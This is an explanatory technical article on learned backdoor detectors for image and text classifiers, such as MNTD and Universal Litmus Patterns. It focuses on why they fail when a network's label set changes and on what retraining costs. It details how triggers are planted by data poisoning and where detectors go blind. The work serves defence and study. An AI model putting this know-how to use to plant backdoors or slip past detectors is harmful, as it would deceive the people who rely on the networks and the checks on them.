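# Using learned backdoor detectors on neural networks with different label sets

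## Backdoors, label sets and detectors trained on other networks

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Organisations often use networks that somebody else trained, and they may want to check them for backdoors before relying on them. One way to do this is to use a classifier that has learned to tell clean networks from backdoored ones by training on many examples of both. Most of these classifiers work only on networks with one particular list of output classes, but the next network to check may have a different list.

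### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To plant a backdoor, they copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original training set plus these copies.

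Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors over all the labelled images, and it cannot distinguish the doctored labels from the correct ones. The network can match the labels on both the plain and the doctored stop signs only by responding to the yellow square, so it learns to do that. The attacker may need very few doctored images. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, poisoned 0.2% of the training images of a ten-class image classifier, and the trigger then worked 87.8% of the time.

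The backdoored sign network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On signs without a sticker, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor and 90.2% for a backdoored version with a flower as the trigger.

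An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the buyer does not know that yellow squares matter, and none of the held-out test photographs has one in the right place. Accuracy on speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the buyer cannot detect this drop without a version of the network that has no backdoor to compare against.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two goals for any backdoor attack: this invisibility, meaning that accuracy on clean test data should stay about the same, and a high attack success rate. For an attack with a single target class (the class the attacker wants the network to output), the success rate is the share of triggered inputs from all the other classes that the network assigns to the target.

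### One target class or many

Attacks differ in which classes they redirect, and where to. Wang and colleagues write this as a function G that takes the true class y of a triggered input and returns the class the network will output instead. In an all-to-one attack, G returns the same target class whatever y is. In an all-to-all attack there are as many target classes as classes, and the usual choice is to move each class on by one:

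G(y) = (y + 1) mod K

Here K is the number of classes, numbered from 0 to K − 1. If stop is 0, speed limit is 1 and warning is 2, the sticker turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, speed-limit signs into warning signs, and warning signs into stop signs. Attacks with several target classes but fewer than K lie in between.

The original sticker attack was narrower than any of these because it relabelled only stop signs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, calls a trigger class-conditional if it works only on inputs from a chosen source class, and global if it works on inputs from any class.

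### Where to look, and with what access

A defender can look for the backdoor in the training data, in the inputs or in the network itself. Dataset-level detection searches the training set for doctored samples, here the stop signs labelled as speed limits. Input-level detection runs after deployment and tries to flag each photograph that carries a trigger. Model-level detection classifies the whole network as backdoored or clean.

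Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, argue for detecting backdoors at the model level. Inspecting the dataset cannot catch an attacker who altered the weights directly, and inspecting inputs adds overhead every time somebody uses the network, whereas a model-level check happens once. They concede that model-level detection is harder. Reese and colleagues also choose the model level, for the more practical reason that organisations take networks from vendors and public repositories and often cannot see the training data.

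The defender's access to the network also matters. A defender with white-box access has the network's structure and all its weights, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs, called queries, and read the probability it gives each class. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives cloud services as the typical black-box case, since their customers see only the outputs.

### Logits, softmax and AUC

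The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes. For class i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from sentiment analysis, in which the network labels a sentence positive or negative and the trigger is the word "really". For "Today is really a good day", a clean network produced logits of 3.68 for positive and −5.23 for negative, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001. A backdoored network produced logits of −3.96 and 1.98, or probabilities of 0.0026 and 0.9974. Many detectors look for this kind of high confidence in the wrong label.

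Detectors usually output a score, and researchers commonly evaluate these scores with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four backdoored-clean pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUC measures only ranking, anyone who has to accept or reject a network still needs to choose a threshold.

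Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, relies on the assumption that a backdoor opens a shortcut from all other classes to a single target class. When Xu and colleagues ran it on networks that classify handwritten digits, it reached an AUC of 0.92 against a single-target attack, but only 0.51, about chance level, against an all-to-all attack, which breaks that assumption.

### Learning the detector from examples

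A learned detector relies on training instead of such assumptions. Xu and colleagues describe the general method, which in principle works for any yes-or-no property of a network.

The defender first trains shadow models, which are networks that do the same job as the suspect model (the network under inspection). Some are clean, and the defender plants backdoors in the others. In the traffic-sign case, the defender trains many sign classifiers and gives half of them backdoors with a random sticker shape, sticker position and target class, because the real attacker's choices are unknown. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues' shadow models averaged 39% accuracy and the clean suspect models averaged 61%, yet the detector scored AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 against two kinds of attack.

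Next, the defender turns each shadow model into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. One common way is to feed every shadow model the same few queries and concatenate its outputs; another is to compute the numbers from the model's weights. The defender then trains a meta-classifier, which is an ordinary classifier whose training examples each describe a whole network and are labeled "clean" or "backdoored". To check a suspect model, the defender computes its feature vector the same way and runs the meta-classifier on it to get a score.

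In Meta Neural Trojan Detection, the version Xu and colleagues built, training also tunes the queries so that the networks' outputs separate clean from backdoored networks as well as possible. The detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, 2020) tunes its queries too.

Learned detectors are attractive because nobody has to specify in advance what a backdoor looks like. Xu and colleagues trained their detector only on single-target backdoors, and it still reached AUCs above 0.98 on all-to-all attacks. But a learned detector gets all its training from the shadow models, so it also picks up features of those models that have nothing to do with backdoors. Yang and colleagues found that both of these query-based detectors did much worse on network architectures that were missing from their training. Xu and colleagues had reported better results, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90 on unseen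 architectures, but they had trained on five other architectures each time, and the variety probably helped.

A new architecture changes the values in the feature vector. A new list of classes can change how many values there are.

### How two label sets can differ

A label set is the list of classes a network can output. Label sets differ most obviously in length. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *image-classification-jun2020*, a collection of traffic-sign networks for testing detectors, in which every network has five classes. Networks in its successor, *image-classification-aug2020*, have between 5 and 25. The number of classes also affects the probabilities a network outputs. If one class has a logit of 2 and all the others have 0, softmax gives that class a probability of 0.79 among 3 classes but 0.24 among 25, so the same logit can mean high confidence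 in one network and low confidence in another.

Label sets of the same size can differ in meaning. Xu and colleagues used handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands, with ten classes each. The feature vectors have the same length in all three cases, so a program would run on any of them without an error, but the fourth number stands for a digit in one case and a spoken word in another.

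Differences in label order are easier to overlook. Two traffic-sign networks may have the same classes but number them differently, so that "stop" is the first output in one and the third in the other. The numbering doesn't affect how the networks behave on the road, but a meta-classifier that has learned to rely on the first output for "stop" will use the wrong class when applied to the second network.

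The largest differences are in the kind of output. With NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, a single detector has to handle three kinds of language network. The first gives a whole text one sentiment label. The second does named-entity recognition, tagging each word as, for example, part of a person's name or a place name. The third answers a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. A target class is harder to define for these spans. In that collection, a trigger in a question-answering network makes it mark the question as unanswerable or give the trigger text as the answer. Lyu and colleagues observed that most existing text detectors dealt with sentence classification and were very hard to extend to tags and spans. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same judgement.

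Retraining can also change a network's label set. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that sorted American signs into three classes, widened its last layer to five outputs and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived the retraining, and the Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but 61.6% of those with the trigger. When the original American network had no backdoor, the trigger changed the Swedish network's accuracy by only 2.5 points. A detector made for three-class networks would fit the original backdoored network but not the retrained one.

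### What "generalises across tasks" can mean

Papers on learned detectors often report that a method generalises across tasks. The phrase covers three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that *the recipe works when retrained for each task*. Xu and colleagues showed this for images, speech, electricity-meter records and film reviews, with an average AUC of 0.97. They trained new shadow models and a new meta-classifier for each task. They say this preparation happens once per task, after which a detector trained on digit networks can be used on other digit networks. However, Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked for image recognition often failed for language, and that moving between domains took their research teams a lot of work.

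A stronger claim is that *one detector works after joint training*, meaning that it is trained on networks from several tasks and tested on new networks from those same tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested this with their detector, TABDet, which they trained on 210 networks covering sentiment, named entities and question answering, and tested on 210 others. They compared it with detectors of the same design trained on each task alone.

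| Task | Test networks | AUC, trained on this task only | AUC, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 68 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Question answering | 96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Named-entity recognition | 46 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Using one detector for three kinds of output is convenient, and the shared training seems to have improved detection on sentence-classification networks. The gains on the other two kinds of network are small enough that they could be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues call the detector task-agnostic, but they tested it only on tasks that were also in the training set.

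For someone examining an unfamiliar network, the most important claim is that a detector transfers to an unseen label set. To support that claim, a researcher would train a detector on, for example, sign networks with 5 and 10 classes, freeze the queries, the meta-classifier and the threshold, and then test it on networks with 25 classes. Testing on a mixture of class counts is not enough. NIST draws the test networks of its 5-to-25-class round from the same distribution as the training networks, so a high score there is evidence that joint training across class counts works, not that the detector transfers to an unseen label set.

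Experiments that sound like tests of transfer can also keep the label set fixed. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the defender's data differ from the attacker's. They trained shadow models for CIFAR-10 on images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but first picked ten of those classes by hand to match the ten in CIFAR-10. The detector performed fairly well, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.94. Readers can quickly check any claim of transfer by listing the label sets used in training and in the test, and seeing whether any appears only in the test.

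## Finding where a detector depends on the number of classes

Before testing a detector on a new label set, one should check whether it can run on one at all. One can usually do this from a description of the method, by tracing the suspect model's outputs into the meta-classifier and noting every size that would change if the model had more classes. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the detector by Xu and colleagues, is a good place to start because little happens between the outputs and the meta-classifier.

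### MNTD's feature vector

Each query goes into the network f, which returns one score for each of its c classes. With k queries, x_1 to x_k, MNTD joins the k sets of scores end to end:

F(f) = [f(x_1), f(x_2), …, f(x_k)]

The result has c × k numbers. The score for class i on query j is at position (j − 1) × c + i, so for a ten-class network the 25th number is the score for class 5 on query 3. Xu and colleagues used ten queries and found that the exact number of queries made little difference.

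The meta-classifier is a neural network with two fully connected layers. It takes F(f) as input and returns a single score, which increases with the suspect model's resemblance to the backdoored shadow models. It gets no other information about the suspect model, not even the class names.

### How MNTD tunes its queries

Clean and backdoored networks give similar outputs on most inputs, so a detector that uses only ten queries needs good ones. MNTD starts with ten queries of random noise and improves them while it trains the meta-classifier. Call the set of queries X and the meta-classifier's weights θ. Training looks for the X and θ that minimise

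Σ L(META(F(f_i); θ), b_i)

where the sum runs over all the shadow models f_i. The label b_i is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and L is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label.

At each step, the defender runs the current queries through the shadow models, scores the resulting feature vectors and computes the penalty. Every operation from a query's pixels to the penalty is differentiable, so the defender can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the penalty, just as for each weight in θ. The defender then adjusts the pixels and θ and repeats. The pixel calculation requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. The defender needs only the suspect model's responses to the ten finished queries.

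When Xu and colleagues left MNTD's queries untuned, the AUC fell by as much as 30%. They also built a variant, MNTD-robust, to resist attackers who know how the detector works. In this variant the meta-classifier's weights are random and never trained, and the defender tunes only the queries. MNTD-robust still reached AUCs from 0.84 to above 0.99 on the nine combinations of task and attack they tried. So the queries alone can hold most of what the detector has learned, and somebody who adapts MNTD to a new label set by replacing only the meta-classifier may be leaving the more important part unchanged.

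### Size: the first weight matrix no longer fits

The meta-classifier's first layer multiplies the feature vector r by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector. W has one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each number in r. If the layer has 20 units, for example, W has 20 rows and 100 columns for CIFAR-10.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes, and CIFAR-100, a sister collection of CIFAR-10, has 100. Xu and colleagues did not test MNTD on either, but the sizes follow from the formula:

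| Suspect model | Outputs | Feature vector, 10 queries | Weights in W, 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 430 | 8,600 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

A detector trained for CIFAR-10 stops with an error when run on a GTSRB network, because a matrix with 100 columns cannot multiply a vector of 430 numbers.

The c in the formula is the number of outputs, which is not always the number of classes. Xu and colleagues' electricity-meter networks separate homes from businesses with a single output, so their feature vectors have 10 numbers instead of the 20 that a two-class network with one output per class would give.

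Forcing the vector to fit is more dangerous than getting the error message, which is easy to notice. If a defender cuts the 430 numbers down to the first 100, the meta-classifier gets all the scores for the first two queries, 14 of the 43 scores for the third, and none for the other seven. Most of the remaining scores are also in the wrong position. For example, position 25 used to hold the score for class 5 on query 3, but now holds the score for class 25 on query 1.

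Padding lets a detector accept networks with more classes than its shadow models had, but doesn't train it to use the extra scores. Suppose the defender reserves 100 slots for each query, fills the first ten with a CIFAR-10 network's scores and puts zeros in the other 90. If all the shadow models have ten classes, those 90 slots contain zeros throughout training. The gradient of the training loss for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that weight multiplies, so the loss never moves the weights on the empty slots from their random starting values. When the detector is given a 100-class network, it multiplies 90% of the scores by these untrained weights, but its output will still look normal.

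Other learned detectors depend on the number of classes in other ways. *One-pixel Signature* (2020) describes a detector that starts from a default image, tries every possible value for one pixel, and records the largest change this causes in the network's prediction. Repeating this for every pixel produces a picture of the network with one channel per class. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the picture contains 7,840 numbers with ten classes and 33,712 with 43. An ordinary convolutional network then classifies the picture as clean or backdoored. The filters in the classifier's first layer span all the channels of the picture, so their size also depends on the number of classes. Detectors that take a network's weights as input instead of its outputs depend on the number of classes because it determines the shape of the last layer.

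With text, the length of the feature vector can change even more between tasks. Lyu and colleagues test 62,599 candidate triggers, inserting each into eight sentences at two positions to make 16 inputs. From these inputs they collect 32 numbers per trigger for sentence classification, 96 for question answering and 228 for named-entity recognition. The raw features therefore total about 2 million numbers for a sentence classifier and 14 million for a named-entity network.

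### Universal Litmus Patterns

Universal Litmus Patterns is the other well-known detector that tunes its queries, called patterns. Kolouri and three co-authors feed M patterns to a network with K classes and concatenate the logits into a vector of K × M numbers. The meta-classifier is simpler than MNTD's and has a single layer followed by a softmax. Training tunes the patterns and the meta-classifier together, as in MNTD, but adds a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With ten patterns, the vector has 100 numbers for CIFAR-10, 430 for GTSRB and 2,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The meta-classifier needs a weight for each number, so K determines its size, as c does in MNTD.

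The paper's "pooling" step, which combines the logits, does not remove the dependence on K, though its name could suggest that it does. Besides concatenation, Kolouri and his co-authors tried taking the maximum or average logit for each class across the M patterns, which gives K numbers instead of K × M. A GTSRB network would then give 43 numbers and a CIFAR-10 network 10. Neither alternative beat concatenation.

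The paper tested the method on four image collections, training separate patterns and a separate meta-classifier for each. With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.90 or 0.96 on GTSRB, depending on the architecture. These results show that the method works when retrained for label sets of 10 to 200 classes. The paper did not test whether patterns trained on one collection work on another.

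Kolouri and his co-authors tested transfer only between architectures, and only on GTSRB. They trained patterns on networks with one fixed design, then ran the patterns on 600 networks from the VGG family and 400 from the ResNet family (two common types of image network), with randomly chosen depths and numbers of filters. They had switched off random units in the shadow models during training to prepare the detector for this variety. The patterns still separated clean from backdoored networks, though somewhat less well when moved from one family to the other. But all of these networks classified the same 43 kinds of sign, so the feature vector always had the same length and each position in it had the same meaning.

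This distinction matters when reading the survey by Guo and colleagues. They write that MNTD "lacks flexibility" because its meta-classifier works only for a fixed feature dimension, whereas they say Universal Litmus Patterns also generalises to architectures with different depths, numbers of neurons and activation functions. Somebody with a ten-class detector and a 43-class network to check would get the same error with litmus patterns, although they could easily read this passage as a reason to switch.

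Both detectors accept new architectures, though perhaps with lower accuracy, and neither accepts a new number of classes. Even for architectures, then, the contrast between them is weaker than the survey suggests. Guo and colleagues describe MNTD's features as the activations of each network's last hidden layer, whose width varies between architectures. But Xu and colleagues define the features as the network's outputs, whose number doesn't depend on the hidden layers, so they could train a meta-classifier on five architectures and run it on a sixth.

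### Order: position 3 has no fixed meaning

Even when the number of classes matches, the weights in W correspond to output positions rather than classes. The third output represents the digit 2 in a digit network and birds in a CIFAR-10 network, so the meta-classifier applies what it learned about the digit 2 to birds.

Reordering the classes can change the verdict even when the classes are the same. For example, a simple meta-classifier might use a sign network's probabilities on a single query, weight them by 3, −1 and −1 in class order, and label the network backdoored if the sum is above zero. If the classes are ordered stop, speed limit, warning and their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 2.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.8, and the verdict is "backdoored". If the same network's classes are ordered speed limit, warning, stop, the sum is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the verdict is "clean".

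A detector has class-order invariance if renumbering the classes never changes its result. Checking this takes little compute and requires no new networks. The defender collects the suspect model's outputs once, applies the same random reordering of the classes to each query's block of outputs, and runs the meta-classifier again. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a few dozen random ones would normally be enough to show whether the scores change, which would mean that the detector depends on the numbering.

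That dependence does no harm as long as the numbering stays the same, and it may even help. If clean digit networks nearly always classify a certain query as an 8, a network that classifies it as a 3 is suspicious, and a detector that did not use the numbering might miss this.

Training on many different target classes reduces the problem but does not remove it. Xu and colleagues chose each backdoored shadow model's target class at random, so their meta-classifier could not simply learn that backdoors lead to one particular class. On GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, Kolouri and colleagues tested their patterns only on pairs of source and target class that were absent from training. Both precautions help a detector find backdoors that lead to different classes, but it can still learn what clean networks normally output at each position, which changes when the classes are renumbered.

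Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) designed the detector in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* to be insensitive to both the number of classes and their order, which they treat as separate requirements. Order is harder to handle when the tasks have different kinds of output, because there may be no correct order to restore. Lyu and colleagues write that a logit from sentence classification "is not comparable with" one from named-entity recognition. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a detector for several tasks has to align their logits without losing the evidence of a backdoor.

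### Values: the same number means something else

Some detectors use the logarithm of each probability, as Lyu and colleagues do. From the softmax formula, using natural logarithms,

log p_i = z_i − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If a network has no preference among its K classes, its logits are all equal and each class has probability 1/K. The log-probability of each class is then −log K, which is −2.30 for 10 classes, −3.76 for 43 and −4.61 for 100, even though the network is equally undecided in each case.

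Changing the number of classes can reverse the meaning of a threshold. Lyu and colleagues look for inputs on which the correct label gets an unusually low log-probability. Suppose a detector trained on ten-class networks has learned to flag log-probabilities of −4 or lower. A log-probability of −4 is a probability of about 0.018. With 10 classes, a uniform prediction would give each label 0.1, so 0.018 is strong evidence against the correct label. With 100 classes, a uniform prediction would give each label only 0.01, so 0.018 is slight evidence for the correct label, but the detector would still raise an alarm.

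Simple corrections help only partly. Adding log K to every value moves the undecided case to 0 for any number of classes, but complete certainty, which was 0 for any number of classes, becomes 2.30 with 10 classes and 4.61 with 100. Dividing by log K instead puts the undecided case at −1 and certainty at 0 for both class counts, but the values in between still differ. For example, a probability of one half becomes −0.30 with 10 classes and −0.15 with 100.

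Universal Litmus Patterns uses raw logits, which avoid the −log K term. However, adding the same constant to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so two networks can make identical predictions with different logits. Summaries of the logits also shift with the number of classes. If the logits were random draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest of 10 would average 1.54 and the largest of 100 would average 2.51, even if neither network had a backdoor.

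Output probabilities can differ between datasets even when the number of classes is the same. Xu and colleagues' clean suspect models were far more accurate on handwritten digits (98%) than on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the CIFAR-10 networks probably spread their probability over more of the ten classes. A detector that has learned the typical confidence of clean digit networks may therefore classify every CIFAR-10 network as abnormal.

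### Why a fixed length is not enough

If every feature vector has the same length, it can be multiplied by W, but the weights in W are still those learned for how high a score should be at each position. A new label set can change both what a position means and the normal level of its score.

Even when a detector's input has a fixed size and doesn't depend on class order, its values can still depend on the number of classes. Suppose a detector keeps only the highest log-probability for each of its ten queries. It then gets ten numbers from any network, and renumbering the classes doesn't change them. But if the network gives every class equal probability on a query, the number is −2.30 with 10 classes and −4.61 with 100. Readers told that a detector "accepts any number of classes" should therefore still check how it handles order and values.

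### The queries depend on the task too

The suspect model's inputs can cause trouble as well as its outputs. An MNIST query is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), while a CIFAR-10 query is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers). The defender can resize an image and copy one grey channel into three colour channels, but MNTD tunes the pixel values to get informative outputs from a particular set of shadow models, and resizing blurs or distorts them.

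The queries also reflect the shadow models. Xu and colleagues noticed that their tuned digit queries emphasised small local patterns, and suggested that this was because most of their backdoored shadow models had small local triggers. Kolouri and colleagues think that each litmus pattern becomes a collection of possible triggers, to which a backdoored network is likely to respond. If they are right, some patterns might still work on photographs from another task, since a small square sticker looks much the same on a road sign and on a picture of a frog. But a pattern also has to produce a recognisable response in the new network's outputs, and the patterns were not tuned to do this for classes the shadow models did not have.

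With text, MNTD's queries may not be real sentences. Words are discrete, so MNTD cannot adjust them gradually. Instead, it tunes the vectors that represent words inside the network and feeds them directly into the suspect model. The defender therefore needs access to the layer that turns words into vectors, and black-box access is not enough. Xu and colleagues gave their film-review networks a fixed, pretrained set of word vectors with 300 numbers per word. In a network with a different set, the same 300 numbers could represent another word or none.

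A defender could replace tuned queries with random noise, which doesn't depend on any particular task. Kolouri and his co-authors tried this as a baseline, training a meta-classifier on the outputs. Noise did well on MNIST, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 depending on the number of queries. The AUCs were only 0.54 to 0.61 on GTSRB and 0.50 to 0.61 on Tiny-ImageNet, little better than guessing.

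## Retraining for a new label set and what it costs

Defenders usually handle a new label set by building a new detector. For example, a defender who has an MNTD detector for CIFAR-10 and needs to check a 43-class traffic-sign network repeats the whole procedure with pictures of signs. The steps are the same for any number of classes, and training the shadow models takes nearly all of the computing time.

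### Clean data for the new classes

The defender first needs correctly labelled, trigger-free examples of every class. Xu and colleagues assumed that defenders have few of these. They gave the attacker half of each training set and the defender a separate 2%, which is 1,200 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, or about 100 per class. Spreading 1,000 images over 100 classes would leave only ten per class, so a longer label set usually means collecting more data.

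### Jumbo learning

Next, the defender chooses which backdoors to plant. Xu and colleagues draw a different random trigger for each backdoored shadow model, a method they call jumbo learning. A single formula covers all the triggers. For an input x, the doctored input x′ and its new label y′ are

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

y′ = y_t

The mask m is 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, so pixels outside the trigger don't change. Each pixel inside it becomes a mixture of the pattern t and the original image, in proportions set by the transparency α. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.6, the pattern has 1.0 and α is 0.5, the result is 0.8. With α = 0, the pattern completely replaces the image inside the mask, like a sticker. A mask that covers the whole image with α = 0.9 produces a faint overlay. The target class is y_t.

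For images, the trigger is a randomly placed square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels in 80% of cases. A quarter of these squares are opaque, and the rest have an α between 0.5 and 0.8. In the other 20% of cases, the trigger fills the image and has an α between 0.8 and 0.95. The pattern's pixel values and the target class are random.

The defender also draws a poisoning ratio p between 5% and 50%. With 1,000 clean photographs and p = 20%, the defender applies the formula to 200 of them, adds the doctored copies to the original 1,000 and trains a network on the result. The defender then draws new settings and repeats the process.

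In this recipe, a new label set changes only the list from which y_t is drawn. A new kind of input changes more, including the trigger, which is a stretch of sound lasting 0.05 to 0.2 seconds for speech and a random phrase of one or two words for film reviews.

The random triggers don't have to look like the attacker's. Xu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 detector on five larger triggers, including an apple, a heart and a watermark, and got AUCs from 0.89 to 0.98. The code that samples attacks is therefore probably the easiest part of a detector to reuse.

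### Training and checking the shadow models

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models for each task. The clean models differed only in their random starting weights. Xu and colleagues also trained 256 more of each kind for validation, which a defender can use to compare versions of the detector and choose a threshold. After training the shadow models, the defender tunes the queries and trains the meta-classifier.

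Planting a backdoor sometimes fails, and a network that does not respond to its trigger is a misleading example if labeled "backdoored". The defender should therefore measure each shadow model's attack success rate before using the model. Reese and colleagues describe such a check for one set of question-answering networks, in which a backdoored network had to score above 0.75 on F1 (a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1) both on clean questions and on questions with the trigger.

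These checks increase the number of networks to train. The TrojAI datasets contain 19,264 networks, but the programme left out another 28,235 that either failed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. One round on sentiment analysis used 2,664 networks and left out 15,464. A defender with looser standards would discard fewer, but should still plan to train more shadow models than the detector needs.

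### What the preparation buys

Xu and colleagues timed the procedure for MNIST on one GeForce RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card. Each shadow model took about 12 seconds, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds:

4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or about 14 hours

The validation models would add 1.7 hours at the same speed. After that, inspecting a network takes 2.6 milliseconds.

The table gives the AUCs for each task. A "pasted" trigger replaces part of the input, and a "blended" one is a faint overlay on all of it. The last two columns are for a version that needs less compute because it trains only on clean shadow models and flags any network that looks different from them.

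| Task | Pasted | Blended | Pasted, clean models only | Blended, clean models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 or less |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Electricity records | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | not tested | 0.50 or less | not tested |

The clean-only version would halve the number of shadow models, and the defender would not have to invent attacks. It works well on electricity records but does no better than guessing on film reviews, and Xu and colleagues leave explaining why to future work. A defender with a new label set could not tell which result to expect without backdoored networks to test it on.

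Full retraining can fail too. *TrojanDec* (2025) applied MNTD to backdoored encoders, which are networks that turn images into general-purpose features that other people use to build classifiers. The encoders had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels. Detection accuracy was between 50.5% and 55.7% across three classification tasks, which is close to chance.

### How many networks must share a label set

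Neural Cleanse needs no shadow models and took 57 seconds per MNIST network in the same comparison. At that rate, it could inspect about 860 networks in MNTD's 14 hours (49,277 seconds), so MNTD saves computing time only if the defender has more networks than that with the same label set. MNTD was also more accurate, which may justify the extra time for fewer networks. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class in turn, so it should slow down as the label set grows.

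Training fewer shadow models reduces the number of networks a defender must check before a learned detector saves time over Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues also trained detectors with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They call the results good, though detection kept improving as they added more models. Training 256 MNIST models takes about 51 minutes, so the total time would match Neural Cleanse's after about 56 networks. A defender with only one or two networks per label set would still fall far short of that number.

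### Larger networks

MNIST networks are tiny. Suppose that the suspect model is a larger image classifier that takes 5 to 10 hours to train on one data-centre GPU. The cost of the shadow models for one label set is then:

| Shadow models | At 12 seconds each | At 5 to 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 minutes | 100 to 200 GPU-hours |
| 256 | 51 minutes | 1,280 to 2,560 GPU-hours |
| 4,096 | 13.7 hours | 20,480 to 40,960 GPU-hours |

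Training 256 shadow models on a single GPU would take between 53 and 107 days. A defender who had to train 256 for each of ten label sets would need 12,800 to 25,600 GPU-hours.

These figures assume that the defender trains each shadow model as thoroughly as the suspect model was trained, which may be unnecessary. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of examples. With 2% of the data and the same number of passes, each network would take 6 to 12 minutes to train, and 256 networks would take 26 to 51 GPU-hours.

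Such poorly trained networks still made useful examples for CIFAR-10, but their usefulness depends on the task. For larger networks that tell cats from dogs, Xu and colleagues gave the defender 10% of the data because these networks were harder to train. Training 256 of the hypothetical classifiers on 10% of the data would take 128 to 256 GPU-hours.

Storage grows as well, because query tuning needs the weights of all the shadow models. Networks in *image-classification-aug2020*, the collection with 5 to 25 classes, average about 160 megabytes, based on totals from Reese and colleagues. At that size, 256 shadow models take up 41 gigabytes, and 4,096 take up 657 gigabytes.

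Differences in architecture can further multiply the amount of training required. NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* has nine architectures, so a detector that needed retraining for each would have to be trained nine times.

### What a defender can carry over

Shadow models are worth keeping for reuse within one label set. MNTD-robust, the variant with a random meta-classifier, relies on this reuse. For each batch of suspect models, the defender can draw new random meta-classifier weights, which an attacker cannot prepare for, and then tune new queries on the old shadow models. On MNIST, this should take minutes instead of 14 hours.

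Shadow models trained on one label set have the wrong outputs for another. The defender could give them new last layers and retrain them briefly, or start all the new shadow models from one pretrained network. Either would be much faster than training from scratch, but the shadow models would be less varied. Reese and colleagues note that networks fine-tuned from one source tend to have similar weights, whereas networks trained from scratch differ much more. A detector trained only on such similar models may do badly on a suspect model with a different origin. The defender would also need to remeasure the attack success rate of each backdoored shadow model, since the old target class may no longer exist.

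The clean data can come from another source. Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on USPS, a set of handwritten digits, after enlarging its images from 16 by 16 pixels to MNIST's 28 by 28. These shadow models classified only 82% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 95% for those trained on MNIST. The detector still found backdoors in MNIST networks with AUCs of 0.988 for pasted triggers and 0.996 for blended ones, almost as high as before.

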